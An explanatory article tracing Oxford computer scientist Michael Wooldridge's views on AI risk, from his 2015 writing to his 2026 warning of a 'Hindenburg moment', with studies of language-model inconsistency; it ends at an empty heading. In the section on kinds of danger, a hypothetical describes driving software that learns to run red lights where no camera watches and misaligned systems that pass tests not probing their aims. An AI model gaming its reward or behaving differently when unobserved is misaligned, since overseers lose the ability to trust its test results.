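# Michael Wooldridge's views on AI risk and his 2026 "Hindenburg" warning

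## Who is Michael Wooldridge, and what did he warn about in February 2026?

Michael Wooldridge (born 1966) is a British computer scientist who holds a chair in the foundations of artificial intelligence at the University of Oxford and has spent much of his career explaining AI to the public. In February 2026, on the eve of a prize lecture at the Royal Society, the United Kingdom's national academy of sciences, he told a newspaper that AI could meet the same fate as the airship. The German airship *Hindenburg* caught fire in front of film cameras while landing in New Jersey in 1937, and Wooldridge says that fire ended airships as a technology. A Hindenburg moment for AI would be a single, highly public disaster that destroys confidence in the whole technology.

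Wooldridge was warning about ordinary software products that companies have rushed to market and that fail publicly at something people trusted them to do. The most famous warnings about AI concern machines that escape human control and, at the extreme, wipe out humanity. Wooldridge does not oppose AI. He has worked in the field for more than 35 years, and he fears, in part, the loss of a technology he thinks is very promising.

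### Career and standing

Wooldridge took his first degree at Wolverhampton Polytechnic, began a PhD in 1989 and finished it in Manchester with a thesis on the logic of systems made up of many interacting programs. His membership page at Academia Europaea, a European academy of scholars, lists a lectureship at Manchester Metropolitan University, then a year in industry as a software architect, then twelve years as a professor at Liverpool. He moved to Oxford in 2012 and became head of its computer science department two years later.

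Wooldridge studies multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents, each with its own goals, interact. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running software or sending messages, to complete a task. The University of Oxford's *Professor Michael Wooldridge elected Fellow of the Royal Academy of Engineering* pointed out that voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa interact only with humans. Wooldridge's field studies what happens when, for example, two people's assistants have to arrange a meeting and the people want different times. Much of the mathematics comes from logic and from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

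Wooldridge helped found the field of multi-agent systems. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Professor Michael Wooldridge FREng* describes "Intelligent agents: Theory and practice", his 1995 article with Nicholas Jennings, as the field's defining publication. The Royal Society elected him a Fellow in May 2026, three months after the warning. In a statement in the University of Oxford's *12 Oxford scientists elected Fellows of the Royal Society* (2026), he took the election as recognition for both himself and the field, "of which I am truly proud to have been a founder".

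Wooldridge gave the February lecture as winner of the Royal Society's 2025 Michael Faraday Prize. The society awards the prize each year to a scientist or engineer with an exemplary gift for explaining science in lay terms, according to its *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture*. The University of Oxford's *Michael Wooldridge Receives Faraday Prize from Royal Society* noted that he was the first computer scientist to win it in its 40 years. By then he had written two popular introductions to AI, a Ladybird Expert guide (2018) and *The Road to Conscious Machines* (2020), and had presented the Royal Institution's Christmas Lectures, a long-running series of science talks for young people, on BBC television in 2023.

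In 2023 Wooldridge became specialist adviser to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models, which are systems trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. These models underlie chatbots like ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and most of today's AI agents.

These credentials support some parts of the warning better than others. Wooldridge can speak with authority about how AI systems work, and as a specialist in game theory he has useful things to say about competition between companies. But whether one accident can turn the public against a technology is a question of history and public opinion, so the evidence matters more there than his standing.

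### The warning

Wooldridge gave the interview to the *Guardian*, and Frank Landymore reported on it for the technology site Futurism in *Oxford Researcher Warns That AI Is Heading for a Hindenburg-Style Disaster*. Wooldridge said the 1937 Hindenburg fire "destroyed global interest in airships" and that "a similar moment is a real risk for AI". He described "the classic technology scenario", in which a very promising technology has had less rigorous testing than anyone would want, while companies face "unbearable" commercial pressure to sell it.

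Wooldridge argues that companies feel pressure to sell AI products quickly, so they release them before testing them enough. Sooner or later, one of these products fails badly in public, and people lose confidence in AI generally, including in systems that had nothing to do with the failure. This loss of confidence is the boldest step in the argument, and it is what the airship comparison adds. A faulty product normally hurts its users and the firm that made it, but Wooldridge claims that the damage here could spread to everyone else's products as well.

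Wooldridge's phrase "a real risk" is fairly modest. It means a disaster is likely enough to worry about, but gives no number or date. Three weeks later, RNZ's *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026), the New Zealand public broadcaster's introduction to a radio item of 10 March, went further and said he predicts that such a disaster is going to happen because of the rush to get AI products to market. His own quoted words support the weaker claim. He can defend that claim by showing that the chain of events is plausible, whereas the prediction would need an explanation of why testing, regulation or luck will not prevent the disaster.

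Three examples of what might go wrong appear across the two accounts:

- a software update for self-driving cars that turns out to be lethal;
- an AI-driven attack on the computer systems of airlines;
- a bad decision by an AI system that brings down a major company.

The car case is the closest match to the *Hindenburg*. A manufacturer can send the same update to a whole fleet, so one mistake could cause many crashes in a short time, and there would be pictures of them. The airline case is less clear because "AI-driven" could mean that criminals used an AI tool to break in, in which case the AI did what its operators wanted, or that an AI agent caused the breach by itself. The company case might not involve any deaths.

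### What kind of danger this is

Three terms from the wider debate about AI help to place these examples, and people often run them together.

A reliability failure is an error that a system makes, without any hostile aim, on a task people trusted it to do. Misalignment means that a system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. If a self-driving car's software mistakes a white lorry for open sky and drives into it, that is a reliability failure, because the software was aiming to avoid obstacles and got one wrong. If the developers instead rewarded the software for short journeys, and it learned to run red lights wherever there was no camera, that would be misalignment, even though the car might drive very competently. More testing helps with both, but a misaligned system is harder to catch because it can perform well on every test that doesn't probe its aims.

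Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The term refers to the size of the harm, whatever its cause. People who worry about existential risk from AI are mostly thinking of misalignment in very capable systems, though a misaligned system can also do small, local damage, as in the example of the car with the red lights.

Wooldridge's car and company examples are most naturally read as reliability failures, and none of his three examples comes close to extinction. This fits his wider outlook. The introduction to his 2025 interview with Johnathan Bi, *The First 80 years of AI, and What Comes Next*, summarized his view as that existential risk has crowded out more pressing conversations about AI.

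The warning is about public trust as well as deaths. An event counts as a Hindenburg moment because of its effect on confidence. A corporate collapse with no casualties would qualify if it persuaded people to give up on AI. A larger number of deaths, spread over years and many separate incidents, might not, because the public would have no single event to react to. So there are two things to fear, the harm to the people in the cars and the possibility that society abandons a useful technology, or abandons it for longer than the facts justify. Someone who thinks AI does more harm than good could accept the whole argument and welcome that abandonment, but Wooldridge plainly would not.

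### Chatbots that pose as people

In the same interview, Wooldridge said that companies want their AI chatbots to seem very human, which he called "a very dangerous path to take". He said people should understand that the systems are "just glorified spreadsheets", tools and nothing more.

Wooldridge suggested that AI systems might do better to talk like the ship's computer in *Star Trek*. In an early episode, the computer replies that it has "insufficient data" to answer a question, in a voice nobody could mistake for a person's. "You would never believe it was a human being," Wooldridge said. Today's users, he said, instead get "an overconfident AI" that answers regardless. His suggestion contains two proposals, that a system should admit when it does not know and that it should not sound like a person. A company could adopt either without the other, but the second is much easier because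 it needs only a change of style.

The point of Wooldridge's spreadsheet remark is that a chatbot is a tool, and nobody should treat it as a friend or an authority. The remark is a good slogan but a poor description of how large language models work. A spreadsheet applies fixed formulas and gives the same correct total every time, which Wooldridge says these models fail to do, so he can hardly have meant the comparison literally.

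Landymore tied the complaint to users who become delusional during long conversations with flattering chatbots, and he linked these episodes to stalking, suicide and murder. He wrote that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had admitted that more than half a million people a week have conversations with signs of psychosis. Landymore added this material himself, and none of his quotes from Wooldridge mention psychosis. The figure also doesn't show how many of these people the chatbot made worse.

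This sort of harm also fits the airship comparison poorly, because it happens in private, to one person at a time, and there may never be a day when everyone sees it. It is connected to the main warning more loosely, through trust. People are more likely to rely on a system for more than it can do when it sounds like a confident human expert, and the more they rely on it, the more a failure will harm them.

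### The interview and the lecture

Wooldridge delivered the lecture, "This is not the AI we were promised", at the Royal Society in London on 18 February 2026, to an audience of several hundred and a live stream. Its tone was much milder than the headlines. According to *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (2026), published by Hertford College, Oxford, where he is a fellow, he stressed that the talk was not a critique of AI. He called systems such as ChatGPT remarkable and "quite marvellously weird". He spoke about the gap between large language models, which match patterns in huge bodies of data, and the precise, logical machines that earlier AI researchers had expected to build.

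Nothing in the written accounts of the lecture suggests that Wooldridge mentioned the *Hindenburg* there. RNZ placed other parts of the warning in the lecture, including the lethal update to self-driving cars, the breach of airline systems and the lasting damage to public trust, but did not mention the airship. The comparison is also absent from the Royal Society's advance summary, Hertford College's report and Simon Mustoe's blog post *What has AI taught us over the last five years?*, which quotes from the recording at some length. Landymore attributed all the remarks to the newspaper. The interview is therefore the secure source for the comparison, and RNZ may have merged two events that fell close together. Short summaries leave things out, though, so he could still have mentioned it briefly in the lecture or in the questions afterwards.

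The complaint about human-like chatbots is better documented as part of the lecture. Mustoe quoted Wooldridge telling the audience that ChatGPT does not get bored when a user walks away, because such systems have no conception of time passing. He went on, "Is it sentient? Is it like us? No!" Hertford College also reported that he said these systems may look like minds on the surface but fall short of what people expect of a rational mind.

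On safety, Wooldridge's lecture and his comments to the newspaper differ mainly in emphasis. Hertford College reported that he ended the lecture with two challenges: understanding these strange systems, which is one of the central scientific problems of our time, and learning to deploy them safely and effectively, which is among the most important technological ones. He told the newspaper what might happen if companies do not wait for these problems to be solved.

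## What had he said about the dangers of AI before 2026?

In the decade before the Hindenburg warning, Wooldridge mostly urged people to worry less about machines taking over and more about ordinary harms, though the harms he had in mind changed considerably. In 2015 he thought the most obvious danger was that AI would work well enough to put huge numbers of people out of a job. By the end of 2023 he was predicting deaths from AI products that companies had not made safe.

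### The 2015 article

In the summer of 2015, Wooldridge and the philosopher Peter Millican, both Oxford professors, wrote a feature called "Has artificial intelligence become a threat?" for *Inspired Research*, the newsletter of Oxford's Department of Computer Science. Each gave his view on the recent suggestion by some commentators that AI might endanger the human race.

Wooldridge began as an enthusiast. He wrote that, after 25 years in the field, he believed recent neural networks were "a real breakthrough". A neural network is a program, loosely inspired by nerve cells, that learns from examples. He cited a Google DeepMind program that had taught itself to play 49 Atari video games using only the picture on the screen.

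He saw no "immediate cause for concern" about human extinction, because each of the new systems could do only a narrow task and such programs seemed bad at thinking far ahead. He thought it unlikely that a machine would become sentient hours after someone switched it on, as the computer Skynet does in the *Terminator* films. But he added that he wouldn't recommend giving an AI program control of the world's nuclear weapons.

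Unemployment worried him more. He expected AI to make a huge number of workers redundant across the world, as factory automation had done in the 1970s and 1980s. He warned that this time skilled workers would lose their jobs too. He offered no remedy and wrote only that we need to think about how society will respond.

This fear, that AI would do people's jobs well enough to make them redundant, is nearly the reverse of his 2026 warning about a Hindenburg moment, which needs a system that fails at its job. On extinction, he said only that he saw no "immediate" cause for concern and no "obvious" existential risk, which leaves room for a danger that is distant or hard to see. Both his reasons were about what the systems of 2015 couldn't do, so they were bound to get weaker as the systems improved.

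Millican agreed about Skynet but worried about power as well as jobs. He imagined share-trading programs that learn to exploit human weaknesses, so that their owners get richer while everyone else's pension fund suffers. He thought voters would have to understand the technology's effects well enough to change the rules of the economy, so he wanted more education in philosophy and critical thinking.

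Wooldridge had a professional stake in AI's success. His university, Oxford, began collaborating with Google DeepMind in November 2014, and Google gave a seven-figure sum to two departments there. One was Wooldridge's, which spent its share on doctoral students. There is no sign that the money shaped his opinions, and he has since criticised AI companies quite harshly.

### The open letter and the Musk grant

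In the same year as the article, Wooldridge signed a letter from people who feared for humanity's survival and took a grant from their programme, though the article might suggest that he wanted nothing to do with them.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works to reduce existential risks, lists Wooldridge among the prominent signatories of its open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Galef (2015) announced the letter for the institute on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*.

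Signing it did not commit him to much. The signatories recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They mentioned "potential pitfalls" but not extinction, so people who disagreed sharply about the long-term danger could all sign. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known writers on the threat from superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), signed it, and so did Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, who has long dismissed that threat. Wooldridge's signature shows that he thought safety research was worth doing, but not that he shared Bostrom's fears.

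Four days after the announcement, Elon Musk pledged $10 million for research to put the letter's proposals into practice, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported at the time. The Future of Life Institute ran the grant programme, and Wooldridge, Millican and the philosopher Paula Boddington won one of its 37 awards. The institute's grant record, *Towards a Code of Ethics for AI Research* (2023), lists Wooldridge as primary investigator and $125,000 as the recommended amount. Bostrom received $1.5 million for a research centre on AI strategy, according to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*.

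The Oxford team proposed to lay the groundwork for a code of ethics for AI researchers. Medicine has long had such codes, and the team wanted to apply what doctors and medical scientists had learned to medical AI, self-driving vehicles and automated trading. They also planned to ask whether a code could help to anticipate and reduce the risks of future research into superintelligence. Wooldridge's own proposal therefore included the long-term worry, although most of the plan was about technology that already existed or soon would.

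Boddington did much of the work, and *AI Researcher Michael Wooldridge* (Kumar, 2016) described the main difficulty she ran into. Codes of professional ethics assume that professionals control what they make. If a building collapses, the engineer can't excuse it by saying that nobody knew it would fall, because engineers are supposed to be able to work that out. The developers of an AI system often don't know how it reaches its decisions, so they can honestly say that they didn't foresee a mistake. Boddington suggested that developers who can't guarantee control should at least tell people how much they know, how much they don't, and what the risks are.

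Kumar illustrated the problem with a trading program that buys the wrong stock, a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian and a medical robot that misses a tumour. All three are reliability failures, and the first two resemble Wooldridge's own examples from 2026. His earliest funded work on AI ethics was therefore closer to the Hindenburg warning than his 2015 article was, although Boddington, not Wooldridge, developed the ideas.

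In June 2016 the team also held a day of discussion in Oxford with researchers on existential risk, including people from Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. A month later it ran a workshop in New York on self-driving cars, automated trading and superintelligence. Boddington's book on codes of ethics for AI came out at the end of 2017 with forewords by Wooldridge and Millican, according to the University of Oxford Department of Computer Science's *Events and News*.

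### The 2020 book

By 2020 Wooldridge was much blunter. *The Road to Conscious Machines*, published in the United States as *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence*, includes the heading "The Singularity Is Bullshit". The book is mostly a history of the field, but it has two chapters on the dangers of AI. "How We Imagine Things Might Go Wrong" covers the dangers shown in the *Terminator* films, and "How Things Might Actually Go Wrong" covers dangers such as unemployment, biased algorithms, autonomous weapons and fake news.

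The singularity is the point at which machines become more intelligent than people. In the version that alarms people, the machines then make themselves even smarter, and humans lose control of them. Wooldridge explained why he didn't expect this in a November 2020 Hertford College essay, *Should we fear The Terminator?*

Wooldridge put the opposing case fairly. He asked how we could control machines vastly more intelligent than people, and why their interests should match ours, a problem known as misalignment. He replied that nobody was close to building such machines. Researchers had spent the previous decade getting computers to do particular things, such as driving a car or recognising a face, and these successes had brought them hardly any closer to general AI, a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities. He reported that at least as many AI researchers rejected the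 singularity as thought it possible.

Wooldridge wrote that it was not "remotely plausible" that we might wake up one morning to find superintelligent machines. Borrowing a comparison from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, he noted that the Boeing 747 took a long, expensive and careful engineering effort. Nobody built it in a garden shed, and it didn't take anyone by surprise. He thought general AI would take longer, if anyone could build it at all, and added that "right now, we still don't know where to start."

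The comparison is a good answer to the Skynet story, in which superintelligence appears overnight. It's a weaker answer to someone who expects large companies to build superintelligence through long, expensive engineering, because that's how Boeing built the 747.

In the essay, Wooldridge also wrote about self-driving cars. Deciding whether to brake or turn is fairly easy, he said, if you know what is around you. The hard part is knowing, for instance, that a certain sensor signal means there is a pedestrian in the road. He was explaining why progress had been slow, and he didn't go on to discuss crashes. But the difficulty he described bears on his later warning, because it is what would make a faulty update to a fleet of cars so dangerous.

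### Broadcasts and interviews in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Media coverage of AI as a threat to humanity grew rapidly from March 2023, when Musk and others called for a halt to developing the next generation of the technology, according to BBC News' *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn*. Wooldridge spent much of 2023 trying to calm people down.

BBC radio interviewed Wooldridge for the 300th edition of its science series The Life Scientific. According to the programme's summary of the episode, *Michael Wooldridge on AI and sentient robots*, he thought the most common fears about AI were "misplaced" and that science-fiction stories could distract people from present dangers such as deepfakes (convincing fake images, video or audio) and election disinformation.

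His Christmas Lectures that December gave an overview of AI. In the first, the Royal Institution audience played a live version of Alan Turing's imitation game, which tests whether a machine's answers to questions can pass as a person's. Wooldridge saw this sort of teaching as a duty. He told an interviewer that if he took public money for his research, and the public was discussing that research, he had to talk about it.

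Wooldridge made his most revealing comments from before 2026 in an interview with Evans (2023), *With the rise of LLMs, what should we really be concerned about?*, on the website of the academic publisher Elsevier. He again dismissed existential risk. "Nobody has ever given me a plausible scenario," he said, and anyone who looked at how ChatGPT works would see that it was not going to crawl out of the computer and take over. He complained that the subject could "suck all the air out of the room", so that nobody discussed the harms that AI was already causing.

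He then described one of those harms. A teenager has worrying symptoms but is too embarrassed to see a doctor or tell an adult, so they ask a chatbot, which gives bad advice. Responsible companies try to block medical questions, but users can get around the block fairly easily, and as the technology spreads, many companies won't be responsible. "People will die as a consequence," he said, because companies were releasing products without proper safeguards.

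This is close to the Hindenburg warning, but the teenager would die in private, and Wooldridge did not suggest in 2023 that such deaths would turn the public against AI. He also blamed irresponsible companies, whereas in 2026 he spoke of commercial pressure, which affects careful companies too.

His other main worry was deliberate misuse. He referred to a scenario that the British government called the "Wild West", in which anyone can get a powerful language model without safeguards and governments can no longer control its spread. With elections coming in Britain, the United States and India, he expected misinformation to cause serious trouble.

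Wooldridge wanted regulators to pay attention to present harms, and he thought social media companies had an obligation to do more to stop obvious falsehoods from spreading, even though critics would accuse them of stifling free speech. He also mentioned a technical idea from his own field of multi-agent systems, in which one language model writes a text and another criticises it, and they continue until they agree on a factual statement. He hoped this might reduce hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that these models produce. He admitted he had no easy answer to the larger problem of letting people innovate without the technology becoming impossible to govern.

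### The House of Lords inquiry

While he was giving these interviews, Wooldridge was also advising the Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, on large language models. Its thirteen members took evidence from 41 expert witnesses and looked at what was likely to happen over the next three years. They published their findings in February 2024 as *Large language models and generative AI*.

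The committee thanked Wooldridge for his help and described his work as mainly expert technical advice. He was also a director at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, which gave evidence to the inquiry. To limit conflicts of interest, he agreed to stay out of policy work on the inquiry's core topics until it ended. The conclusions are the committee's, and the report doesn't show which of them, if any, he influenced.

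The committee sorted the dangers by size and gave a judgement on each.

| Type of risk | What the committee meant | How likely it thought this was | What it wanted done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Criminals and hostile states use AI to make cyberattacks, terrorism, child abuse images and disinformation cheaper and easier | A credible threat already | Government and industry should quickly expand existing defences |
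| Catastrophic | More than 1,000 deaths in the UK, or damage above £10 billion | Unlikely within three years, but possible | Government should look for warning signs and make safety tests compulsory for high-risk models |
| Existential | A global threat to human life | Almost certainly not within three years, and very probably not within ten | Government should keep watch, but not let this distract it from nearer dangers |

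The committee called concerns about existential risk "exaggerated". Wooldridge was telling interviewers something similar at the time, but the committee may not have got this view from him. Many other people held it, and the committee could have heard it from others among its dozens of witnesses.

The committee was less reassuring about catastrophic risk. There were no agreed warning signs of a coming disaster, which it called an "intelligence blind spot". One scenario it considered plausible resembles a Hindenburg moment. Operators might connect AI models to the systems that run water, gas or electricity supplies, or use software from suppliers who had done so. If a model then failed suddenly, it could cut off the supply, and engineers might find the fault extremely hard to fix because nobody can trace how these models reach their answers.

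Two of the witnesses explained why this is harder with AI than with older technology. John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at York, said that civil aviation designs its software so that engineers can find and fix faults quickly. The committee cited a 2014 failure in British air traffic control, where engineers found the bug within 45 minutes. McDermid did not believe that anyone could yet analyse a large language model in this way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that the nuclear industry has to show how likely a sudden catastrophic failure is, and that AI developers couldn't do so. This evidence supports Wooldridge's later complaint about testing better than anything he had said himself by then. It shows that even a company willing to take its time would not have known how to test its model to aviation standards.

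When the Lords debated the report in November 2024, the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, thanked Wooldridge again and said that the greatest danger was missing the opportunities that AI offered. Parallel Parliament's copy of the official record, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), shows that Lord Knight was more worried. Lord Knight, who had joined the committee after it finished the report, agreed that a catastrophe was not imminent but said that AI could pose a risk of extinction and that government should regulate with this in mind.

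### The 2025 interview

In March 2025 the interviewer Johnathan Bi asked Wooldridge to defend the rude heading in his book. Wooldridge called the singularity story "deeply implausible" (Bi, 2025, *Transcript for Interview with Michael Wooldridge*).

He also offered two explanations for why intelligent people take the story seriously. The first is that even if the chance of extinction is tiny, the harm would be so enormous that the expected harm is still worth worrying about. Wooldridge described this argument without really criticizing it. The second is psychological: Frankenstein's creature turns on the man who made it, and the fear that your own child might turn on you is "almost primal". That may well explain why the story is popular, but it doesn't show that the story is false.

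He said the debate had become "slightly hysterical" after the release of ChatGPT. He thought it had since calmed down and better reflected the actual state of the technology.

### What stayed the same and what changed after ChatGPT

Throughout these ten years, Wooldridge rejected the Skynet story and told people to look at more immediate problems. His impatience with talk of extinction predated ChatGPT, as the 2020 heading shows, but grew with the publicity of 2023. In 2015 he was willing to put his name beside Bostrom's and to study superintelligence as part of a grant, but by 2023 he was describing the whole subject mainly as a distraction.

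Wooldridge largely continued to dismiss the danger, but his reasons changed. In 2015 and 2020 he relied on the technology's limits, above all that each system could do only one narrow task. That argument became hard to use once a single model could translate, summarise, write code and hold a conversation, and the Lords committee defined large language models as a type of general-purpose AI. He instead stressed to Evans that there is no mind behind the screen, only "a statistical algorithm" that does not think or want anything. This argument is about what the machines are rather than what they can do, and many people who worry about existential risk would reply that a system can do great damage without having a mind.

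He had also underestimated how abruptly AI could advance, although the advances did not amount to Skynet. In 2020 he had used the Boeing 747 to argue that big advances in AI would not arrive without warning. In 2023 he told Evans that large language models were like "weird things beamed down to Earth", and that they had suddenly made possible things that had been only a matter for philosophers three years earlier. Some research groups in his own department were abandoning projects that no longer seemed relevant.

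The harms he feared changed as the technology did. In 2015 he was mostly concerned about job losses, whereas in 2023 he talked about bad advice, disinformation and unsafe products, which are dangers of a system that millions of people can talk to directly. He also looked to different people to prevent these harms. The grant project was about the ethics of researchers, but by 2023 he was talking about companies and the regulators who should be watching them.

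Wooldridge's idea that AI could lose the public's confidence predates 2026. In the 2020 essay, he wrote that AI had at times had a reputation among scientists "somewhat akin to homeopathic medicine", because early researchers had promised human-level machines by 2000 and made little progress towards them. In 2026 he warned that the field could lose its good name again, this time because companies had persuaded people to trust their products with too much.

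## Why does he think today's AI fails unpredictably?

Wooldridge's technical complaint about large language models is that they can do things most people can't and then get something easy wrong, with no warning. If they failed only at hard tasks, people could easily keep them away from dangerous jobs. In the Faraday lecture he said these failures happen because the models match patterns, whereas earlier researchers had expected AI to calculate its answers.

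He calls the older ideal "algorithmic intelligence". According to Hertford College's account of the lecture, this means a computer works out precise, reliable answers to well-defined problems.

### One problem, two methods

Neil Richardson, who wrote up the lecture for the research network Responsible AI UK, mentions a problem that a language model can solve. It comes from the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad and asks for all positive whole numbers a, b and p, with p prime, for which

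a^p = b! + p.

Here b! means 1 × 2 × … × b, so 4! is 24.

It is easy to write an algorithm that solves a small version of this. If a and b run from 1 to 10 and p is 2, 3, 5 or 7, there are 400 combinations. A program tries each one and prints those where the two sides are equal. It prints (2, 2, 2), because 4 = 2 + 2, and (3, 4, 3), because 27 = 24 + 3.

This program is trustworthy because it is what logicians call sound and complete. A sound method gives only correct answers, and this program checks every combination before printing it. A complete method finds an answer whenever one exists, or every answer when the problem asks for them all, and this program tries every combination within its range. A program that stopped at its first success would be sound but incomplete, and one that printed all 400 combinations would be complete but unsound.

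A language model may also answer (2, 2, 2) and (3, 4, 3), perhaps because it learned from web pages that discuss the problem or because it writes out some working. Suppose we add 1 to the right-hand side to get a^p = b! + p + 1. The programmer changes one line, and the program prints three new answers: (2, 1, 2), (3, 3, 2) and (2, 5, 7). The language model might get these too, but it might also repeat the two famous answers because the question looks almost the same. Its method is neither sound nor complete, so even its correct answers need checking.

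A serious drawback of the algorithmic method is that somebody has to state the problem exactly. Nobody can write an equation for whether a letter sounds polite or whether a shape in the fog is a pedestrian. People use language models largely because most of what they want done can't be stated exactly.

### How a language model chooses its words

Richardson reports that Wooldridge compared the models to the autocorrect on a phone. They learn from a staggering amount of text, about 500 billion words for GPT-3, the model that OpenAI released in 2020. Suppose a user asks such a model when the bridge in a small town opened, and the model has so far written "The bridge opened in". The next word comes about like this, with invented numbers:

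1. The software splits the text so far into words and parts of words, and turns them into numbers.
2. A neural network uses these to calculate a probability for everything that could come next. It might give "1931" 40%, "1932" 30%, "1928" 20% and "1935" 10%.
3. The software picks one at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Say it picks "1932".
4. It adds "1932" to the text and goes back to the beginning. The next words might be "to replace a ferry".

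All four years make equally good sentences, but at most one is true. If thousands of web pages had given the date, the correct year would probably have scored close to 100%, which is why these models do well on famous facts. When the training text contains little evidence, the probabilities still add up to 100%, and the software still picks an answer that reads just as smoothly. RNZ was describing this when it reported Wooldridge's view that learning from probabilities makes AI swing from highly accurate to completely fabricated answers.

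Picking words at random also makes answers vary. With the numbers above, two users who asked the same question would get the same year only 30% of the time. If a company set the software to pick the most likely word every time, everyone would get "1931", but that answer may still be wrong.

The comparison with autocorrect leaves some things out. Companies train their models further to favour answers that people or automatic tests rate highly, and many models now write out long working before they answer. Predicting the next word can also take more than memory. Richardson mentions that GPT-3 picked up the idea of "taller than" although nobody had built it in. To finish the sentence "Ann is taller than Bob, Bob is taller than Carl, so the tallest is", a model has to work out the answer, at least in effect. The comparison describes how the words are produced but sets no limit on how clever the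 calculation behind them can be. Wooldridge's stronger point is that even a very clever calculation of this kind doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

### Does it give the same answer twice?

The Royal Society's advance summary of the lecture called the models "hopelessly inconsistent". By late 2026, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) had provided a good test of this by putting 544 questions to 18 models. The researchers, all at Google, wanted questions that people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

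The questions come in 136 families, each with four versions of the same task that differ in small ways, such as names or layout. Four people tried the original version of each, and the researchers kept a family only if at least three got it right. Each model answered every question six times, without tools.

The strictest score estimates how often a model would get all four versions right four times each, or sixteen correct answers in all. A model that gets three versions right every time and the fourth right in five of six attempts scores only a third for that family, because 5 of the 15 ways to choose four of those six attempts exclude the wrong answer.

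| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in sixteen | Right all sixteen times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (ranked 1st) | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (5th) | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (9th) | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (18th) | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The top five models got 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on the strict score. Even the weak models could do the task at least sometimes in nearly every family.

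"Hopelessly inconsistent" is now too harsh a description of the best models. GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.9% chance of getting a question right at least once in four tries and a 97.5% chance of getting it right all four times, so asking again hardly ever changed the result. Its failures were mostly on questions it got wrong every time.

Wooldridge's claim that AI fails unpredictably holds up better. Among the top twelve models, when a family caused any trouble, usually only one of its four versions did. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version. All 18 together got that version wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, but made only 11 mistakes on the other three versions combined. Someone who had tested only those three would have concluded that the models could do the task.

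The kinds of mistake are surprising too. About three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. On maths and rule-following, where algorithmic intelligence ought to have the advantage, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98% even on the strict measure. Written working seems to explain much of this success. When the researchers turned Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort down from high to low, its strict score for maths and rule-following fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its score for vision barely moved. Mistakes like the one with the altered Olympiad problem, where the model solves the familiar version of a puzzle or accepts a false premise, made up only 8% of wrong answers.

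We can't use the exam to estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that at least one earlier model had already got wrong. We also can't use it to conclude that models are less consistent than people, because the human volunteers, who averaged 90.8% on the original questions, tried them once, not sixteen times. If each try had an independent 90.8% chance of success, a person would get all sixteen right only about 21% of the time. People would probably do better, since someone who can count mugs once can usually do it again, but we don't know by how much.

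AI agents have a similar problem. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each of a set of research tasks and simulated airline customer-service tasks. Agents that could do a task often did not succeed on all five runs, even though the researchers had turned off random word choice wherever they could. The agents coped well when a tool broke, but merely rewording the instructions made many of them do worse. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose quickly but reliability improved only a little. The researchers used just two sets of tasks, and their newest models, from mid-2026, are older than the top models in *Humanity's First Exam*.

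### Does it change its mind when it should?

According to Hertford College, Wooldridge said that the models struggle to revise their beliefs coherently when they get new information. According to Mustoe's blog, he said they cannot do it at all, which is plainly too strong. If you tell a chatbot that your meeting has moved to Tuesday, it will normally use the new day. Mustoe also reports his more defensible point that once a company has trained a model, there is very little scope to undo what it has learned. A correction in a conversation changes only the text the model is working from, not the model itself.

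Recent studies have found that models sometimes revise their answers too little when the evidence changes, and sometimes too much. *DeltaLogic* (2026) tested small models on logic problems in which one premise changed after the model had answered. Some kept their old answer, while others fell back on expressing uncertainty. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) found that models tended to drop an answer when someone withdrew some of the support for it, even if the answer was still justified. This fits the Royal Society summary, which describes the models as "comically suggestible".

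Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, gives the exact amount by which evidence should change a belief. If you think a claim is as likely as not, and then see evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, you should become 75% sure of the claim. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), a study from Wooldridge's university, found that language models generally break this rule when they take in evidence during a conversation, but that models with suitable tools could already make complex updates.

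Bigger and newer models weigh evidence better. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, compared seven models of different sizes and found that the larger ones updated more accurately and occasionally matched the ideal. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested whether two findings together moved a model as far as their separate effects implied they should. The odds from Qwen3, an open model answering without written working, were typically off by a factor of nearly six. Those from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's stronger models, were off by about 6%. A model could pass this test and still give all evidence too much weight, but such a large improvement considerably weakens Wooldridge's charge against the leading models.

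### Does it know its limits?

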